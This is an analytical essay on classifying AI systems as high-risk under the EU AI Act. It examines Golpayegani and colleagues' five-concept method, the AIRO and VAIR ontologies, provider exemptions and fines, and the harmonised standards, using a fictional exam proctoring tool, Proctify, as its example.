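All the systems discussed so far have a fairly specific use. A general-purpose assistant may be able to draft emails, rank job applicants and mark essays, so its provider has no obvious answer to the question about purpose. In their 2023 slides, Golpayegani and colleagues say that those responsible for deciding whether a system is high-risk include providers of general-purpose AI that others might use in a high-risk system. But they clearly designed the five questions with a single use in mind.

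The European Commission looks at everything the provider says about the assistant, including instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documentation. If these present the assistant as suitable for all sorts of tasks and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission considers those uses part of the intended purpose, which makes the assistant high-risk. Excluding them in a sentence in the terms of service is not enough if, for example, the provider's advertising shows a recruiter using the assistant to rank CVs.

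Leaving out information therefore makes a high-risk classification more likely under the draft, but less likely under the checklist. If a provider enters a broad purpose such as "answering questions", that purpose will match none of the specific purposes in the rules, and the checklist will classify the system as not high-risk.

Golpayegani makes another suggestion that is more useful here, that providers publish a machine-readable policy listing both the intended uses and the uses they rule out. Her sample policy for Proctify permits only the detection of prohibited behaviour by students during tests, and requires the deployer to train its staff not to rely too heavily on the output. The provider of an assistant could use the same format to exclude every use in Annex III. A program could check that the exclusions are complete, but not whether the provider's advertising contradicts them.

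Customers can still ignore such a policy. If a company changes the intended purpose of an assistant that is not high-risk to one on the list, that company may take on the provider's legal duties. A provider also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a product into modules that look harmless individually, because the Commission assesses them together if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. It applies this to AI agents too.

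### Is a list the right approach?

Some critics think the list takes in too much. The e-Assessment Association, an industry body, argues in its response to the draft, *Not all AI in assessment is high risk*, that AI in assessment is "not a single use case", since it can also help to design assessments and draft questions. This is true, but it counts more against careless guidelines than against the list itself, because drafting questions and watching candidates are different purposes that the five concepts easily separate.

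A more serious criticism is that the list leaves out uses that can do just as much damage. For example, 3(d) covers software that detects cheating in exams but not software that detects plagiarism in dissertations, because students write their dissertations unsupervised. Yet a false accusation of plagiarism in a dissertation can harm a student as badly as a false accusation of cheating in an exam.

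The wording of the high-risk criteria is another weakness. In *AIAL Feedback to European Commission's AI Act High-Risk Targeted Consultation*, Del Pozzo Schneider and Pandit (2025), the latter a co-author of the 2023 paper, told the Commission that the criteria needed clarification because of undefined terms, uncertain scope and contradictions, including in how they interact with EU data protection law. Their feedback concentrated on education, where Proctify looks like an easy case.

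The main reply to these critics is that Annex III can change. The Act provides for a yearly review, and the Commission can amend both the listed uses and the four grounds for exemption. Whoever maintains Golpayegani's rules can edit them to match, but this only makes it easier to follow the law and does not help people harmed by a use that the Commission has not yet listed. An amendment may also depend on facts missing from old descriptions, and Golpayegani and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 article that such changes create uncertainty about what information to keep.

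Replacing the list with a general test of harm would close some of these gaps, but every provider would then have to judge severity for itself, without agreed thresholds. A list with gaps seems preferable, provided the Commission updates it.

The draft guidelines are also a good test of the rules written by Golpayegani's team. They contain many short descriptions of systems, each with the Commission's view on whether the system is high-risk, outside the list or exempt. The team did not invent these examples, so encoding them and comparing the results with the Commission's views would be much more informative than the pairs of synthetic cases in the thesis. The rules would probably do well on systems that are clearly on or off the list, and badly on exempt ones.

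## The provider's own decision and the standards meant to support it

A provider decides whether its system is high-risk before selling it. No authority has to approve that decision, though a regulator may check it afterwards. In their sample description of Proctify, the exam monitor, Golpayegani and colleagues name a fictional company, AIEduX, as the provider and a university as the deployer. Classification is easy for AIEduX because Proctify matches point 3(d) and qualifies for no exemption, so most of the company's work comes after that step.

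### Who counts as the provider

The company that built the system is not always the one that has to answer for it. In their 2023 slides, Golpayegani and colleagues point to Article 23a of the Council's draft, under which other parties could take on the provider's duties. The rule is now in Article 25. A distributor, deployer or anyone else becomes the provider if they:

- put their own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market,
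- substantially modify a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or
- change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

A university that runs Proctify as instructed is only a deployer. But if it buys webcam software meant for counting people in lecture halls and uses it to catch cheats, it becomes the provider and must produce technical documentation for software it did not write. The original supplier has to cooperate and share information, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. This exception gives suppliers a reason to publish the list of excluded uses that Golpayegani proposes.

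The university can compare its own answers for the five concepts with those AIEduX gave. If they differ, it should find out whether it has become the provider.

### When to decide again

Golpayegani and colleagues give two reasons to revisit a classification: a substantial modification of the system, or an amendment to Annex III. Their examples of a substantial modification are a change to any of the five concepts, a change to the risk management process, and a change of training data.

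This is a sensible prompt, but it combines two decisions: whether the system is still high-risk, and whether the earlier proof of compliance still holds. The final Act also excludes changes that the provider planned for in its first conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements. The sample description of Proctify includes one such "pre-determined change", a change of model.

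| Change | Do the five answers change? | What AIEduX has to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| It sells Proctify to employers for testing job applicants | Yes | Classification and proof of compliance |
| It replaces the model, as planned in the first assessment | No | Neither, if the results stay within the plan |
| It retrains the model on new data, unplanned, and accuracy suffers | No | Proof of compliance |
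| It lets an identity checker bar students without asking a proctor | Possibly not | Classification, because an exemption may no longer apply |
| The Commission amends point 3(d) | No | Classification |

Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis (2025) point out that the Commission can update Annex III through delegated acts, whereas changing the list of banned practices in Article 5 takes the ordinary legislative procedure, which can last several years. Annex III can therefore change fairly quickly, so a provider needs to watch it more closely than Article 5.

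Some changes happen entirely outside the product. For *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (2024), Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues interviewed a compliance expert who wanted companies to redo their assessment whenever the social context changes. The expert gave the example of a national system for estimating the job prospects of different groups, which was unusable during the COVID-19 pandemic. The system could have kept the same code and five answers throughout. The Act deals with this kind of problem mainly by requiring providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, which doesn't help if the provider classified the system as low-risk.

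### Claiming an exemption, and getting it wrong

Suppose AIEduX also sells the identity checker, and a human proctor handles every mismatch. The Commission's draft guidelines would exempt such a tool. Under Article 6(4), AIEduX must still document its assessment before putting the tool on the market and give the documentation to a national authority on request. Article 49(2) also requires it to register itself and the tool in the EU database.

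The 2023 analysis included neither duty. The Council's draft had a looser exception for systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision.

The Commission proposed that the 2026 amendment drop the registration duty for exempt systems, but the European Parliament and Council kept it and simplified the entry to reduce costs. Under the 2024 text, providers had to give the intended purpose, the ground for exemption and a short summary of the reasons. Providers preparing an entry now can check the current fields in, for example, Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the amendments in the text of the Act.

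If a market surveillance authority suspects that a provider has wrongly claimed an exemption, it can evaluate the system under Article 80. If the system turns out to be high-risk, the authority orders the provider to bring it into compliance by a deadline. The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline, or if it misclassified the system to get around the requirements. The maximum fine for breaching a provider's duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies. The maximum for giving an authority incorrect or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

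A provider that makes an honest mistake and promptly corrects it may therefore avoid a fine, so a dated record of its reasoning is worth keeping. The report from the web checklist would be a start, but it records the five answers and not why an exemption applies.

The duties to document and register apply to providers who accept that their system is on the Annex III list and then claim an exemption, but not to providers who conclude that their system was never on the list. The provider of crime-pattern software who chooses the convenient description of its purpose therefore avoids both the classification and the paperwork, and the authority has no database entry to start from. Misclassification is probably more common among these unregistered systems than among registered exemptions, though nobody can measure it yet.

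### Evidence that other people can use the five questions

Self-assessment works only if people other than Golpayegani can answer the questions. The most detailed evidence on this comes from a template that Bogucka and colleagues developed at Nokia Bell Labs for reporting an AI system's impacts. It opens with a description of the system's use under the five concepts, for which the researchers suggest VAIR as a source of terms. Later parts cover risks, mitigations, benefits and governance.

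The researchers began with the Act, the risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI. Two compliance experts helped them organise the material into a first version. The researchers then revised it over several rounds with 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts, until no significant new problems came up.

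The researchers tested the final version of the template on a real app that assists people in meetings. Two of the app's developers responded to 32 statements, and the researchers entered the responses in the template by hand. Eight practitioners and five compliance experts then read the resulting report and a more conventional one, and rated both on 12 statements using a five-point scale.

The participants found the new report more complete than the conventional one, and broader in its coverage of the system and its impacts. They rated both very highly for ease of use. One researcher said the five-part description "sticks with you". Participants also rated the new report's alignment with three frameworks, and gave it the lowest ratings for the AI Act.

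The study says little about classification, however:

- The participants read a completed report. They did not answer the five questions themselves, so the study cannot show whether two people would give the same answers.
- The conventional report described the use in full sentences, but it also grouped the risks differently and left out the benefits. Any of these differences could explain the ratings.
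- All eight practitioners worked for one large technology company, and they described only one system.

One engineer was convinced that the meeting app was high-risk because the report cited sections of the Act beside the app's risks. This is a warning sign, because an app that only writes up minutes is not on the Annex III list, however many risks its report mentions. An app that evaluates employees' performance may well be on it. Golpayegani and colleagues count the study as a validation of their five-concept structure, but that seems to claim more than the study supports.

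They also reviewed how other researchers have used their work. As of July 2026, they had found 63 studies citing the 2022 paper on AIRO and 58 citing the 2023 paper. Ten appear in both groups, so the total of 121 seems to represent 111 separate works. A study could fall into more than one category.

| How the study used the work | Citing the AIRO paper (63) | Citing the 2023 paper (58) |
|---|---|---|
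| Background information | 9 | 21 |
| Related work | 36 | 23 |
| Reuse of the legal analysis | 3 | 14 |
| Reuse of the ontologies | 22 | 8 |
| Adoption of the development method | 1 | 1 |
| Evaluation | 0 | 2 |
| Planned future use | 3 | 1 |

About a quarter of the works citing the 2023 paper reuse its legal analysis, a good share for an academic paper. But one laboratory, Nokia Bell Labs, could account for more than half of the 14 works that reuse it, since the team lists eight of the laboratory's papers that adopted the five concepts. The other industrial user, IBM Research, used AIRO for a system that manages AI risks. The team excluded Golpayegani's own first-author papers but not necessarily those of her co-authors, and it sorted the citations itself, using Anthropic's Claude to help summarise them.

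The second evaluation in the table assesses VAIR as an ontology. For *A Linguistic q-Rung Orthopair ELECTRE II Algorithm for Fuzzy Multi-Criteria Ontology Ranking*, Sooklall and Fonou-Dombeu (2025) asked four experts to rate 19 ontologies related to machine learning on seven criteria, including documentation, maintenance, clear concepts and support for automated reasoning. The algorithm compares the ontologies in pairs, and one outranks another if it does better on enough criteria without doing much worse on any. VAIR came eighth, and it tied for sixth in a second ranking that used measurements such as size instead of expert opinion.

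Even eighth place may be too high. The experts' individual ratings for VAIR on the first two criteria are identical to those for MLSO, another ontology in the set. Yet VAIR has the top combined score on both criteria and MLSO has a middling one, which looks like an error. The experts judged how well VAIR is built and how well it expresses machine learning concepts, which matters to a programmer choosing an ontology, but they did not check whether anyone using it would classify a system correctly.

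### What a harmonised standard would do for AIEduX

Once AIEduX has accepted that Proctify is high-risk, it has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. *An Open Knowledge Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements* (Hernandez, Golpayegani and Lewis, 2024) describes two kinds of conformity assessment, self-certification by the provider and certification by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The Act provides for self-certification in education, so AIEduX checks its own quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers Proctify.

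The requirements themselves are general. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, for instance, without giving a figure. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and the Commission publishes references to them in the EU's Official Journal. If AIEduX follows one, authorities must presume under Article 40 that Proctify meets whatever requirements the standard covers, though they can rebut this presumption of conformity with evidence. AIEduX may comply some other way, but then it has to show for itself that Proctify meets the requirements.

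The presumption of conformity does not cover classification, so a company could follow every standard and still be wrong about whether its product is on the Annex III list.

The lack of standards affects providers of some biometric systems more directly. They can certify their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise, they need a notified body. A company selling facial recognition therefore has more reason than AIEduX to worry about delays in the standards.

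### The missing standards

In 2023, Golpayegani and colleagues examined the work of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international subcommittee that writes AI standards. The EU's own standards did not exist yet, and SC 42's were the obvious ones to build on. On their conference slides, they concluded that SC 42 had no certifiable standards that would help a provider demonstrate compliance with the Act. They said standards were needed in particular for producing documents, such as the technical documentation under Article 11, and for record-keeping under Article 12.

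A standard is certifiable if an outside auditor can check an organisation or product against it and issue a certificate. To allow this, the standard must set firm requirements, typically with the word "shall". ISO/IEC 23894, the 2023 standard on AI risk management, contains guidance instead, so a company can use it but cannot be certified against it.

ISO/IEC 42001 partly filled this gap in December 2023, six months after the conference. It specifies an AI management system, and organisations can be certified against it. Hernandez and colleagues considered it a strong candidate for adoption in Europe. But the certificate covers how a company manages AI, not whether a particular product is accurate or fair. In the sample description, Proctify conforms to ISO/IEC 42001 and to ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. Both standards may help AIEduX organise its work, but neither gives it the presumption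 of conformity.

In their 2026 article, Golpayegani and colleagues still rely on international standards to interpret the Act:

| Part of the Act | International standards the team uses |
|---|---|
| Risk management | ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management, ISO 31000 on risk management in general, ISO 31073 on risk vocabulary |
| Documentation and information sharing | ISO/IEC 22989 on AI terminology, ISO/IEC 42001 on management systems |

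Golpayegani and colleagues do not list Article 12 among the sources for the ontologies. They have made more progress on documentation, with queries that extract the information for the technical documentation from a structured description, and a catalogue format for entries in the EU database. These tools could save AIEduX a lot of copying, but they are not standards and do not establish how much detail is enough. They also do not provide for the event logs that Proctify has to keep while it runs.

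Golpayegani sits on JTC 21, the joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC that writes the harmonised standards. In October 2025, the committee's draft standard on quality management, prEN 18286, went out for public comment. The committee wrote it specifically for the Act, which suggests that ISO/IEC 42001 will not be sufficient without changes. In their 2026 article, Golpayegani and colleagues report that the deadline for the harmonised standards has passed and that the full set is still unpublished. The postponement gives AIEduX until December 2027, but it cannot yet base its compliance programme on a complete set of standards.

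Some questions will remain after the standards are published. Hernandez and colleagues note that the Act defines high-risk systems by specific uses, while the standards apply to AI in general. They give the example of speech recognition that misunderstands some accents. An error rate that is tolerable when assessing primary school pupils might not be when dispatching ambulances, and a general standard won't give the provider a threshold for each use. Many companies also have their own risk procedures already and will want to know which parts they can keep. These questions matter most to small providers, because the paper cites an estimate of €193,000 to €330,000 for demonstrating compliance.

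They propose splitting the Act and the standards into individual requirements and linking them in a public database. An auditor could then see whether a standard omits a requirement, uses a term differently, or only recommends what the Act requires. If AIEduX "shall" test for something under the Act but "should" test for it under a standard, following the standard is not enough. This seems more useful than a label saying that a standard "supports" Article 9, although somebody still has to judge whether two differently worded requirements mean the same thing.

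### Whose risk the standards manage

A deeper objection is that ISO's standards address the wrong kind of risk. ISO 31073 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where the objectives are the organisation's and the effect can be good or bad. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and is concerned with people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Golpayegani and colleagues attribute the objection to Soler Garrido and colleagues at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, who analysed the plans for standards in 2023.

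The two definitions can lead to different decisions. Proctify's sample description includes a risk of inaccuracy for students with darker skin. For AIEduX, the loss might be a few complaints and a cancelled contract, which it could reasonably accept. But a student whom the university wrongly punishes for cheating could be severely harmed, and AIEduX's profits elsewhere would not offset that harm.

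The team's answer is AIRO's distinction between consequences and impacts. A consequence may affect only the organisation's objectives, but an impact always falls on individuals, groups, society or the environment. For Proctify, a false alarm would be the consequence and an unfair penalty for the student the impact. AIRO also defines risk as a state of uncertainty about an AI system that could cause harm, which excludes the positive risks that ISO's definition includes.

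The separation is a good way to keep ISO's vocabulary while still considering the student. It also fits ISO/IEC 42001 better than the objection might suggest, because that standard requires organisations to assess potential consequences for individuals and societies, including their human rights, as Bogucka and colleagues note. The objection is stronger against general risk standards such as ISO 31073, from which AIRO takes much of its risk vocabulary.

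AIRO gives a company a place to record harm, but it does not make the company look for harm or give it enough weight. AIEduX could list a false alarm as a consequence, leave the impact blank and still have a valid AIRO description. VAIR has too few terms for impacts to prompt the company much. A simple improvement would be a SHACL rule that rejects any risk with no stated impact on people, or at least requires the provider to explain why there is none.
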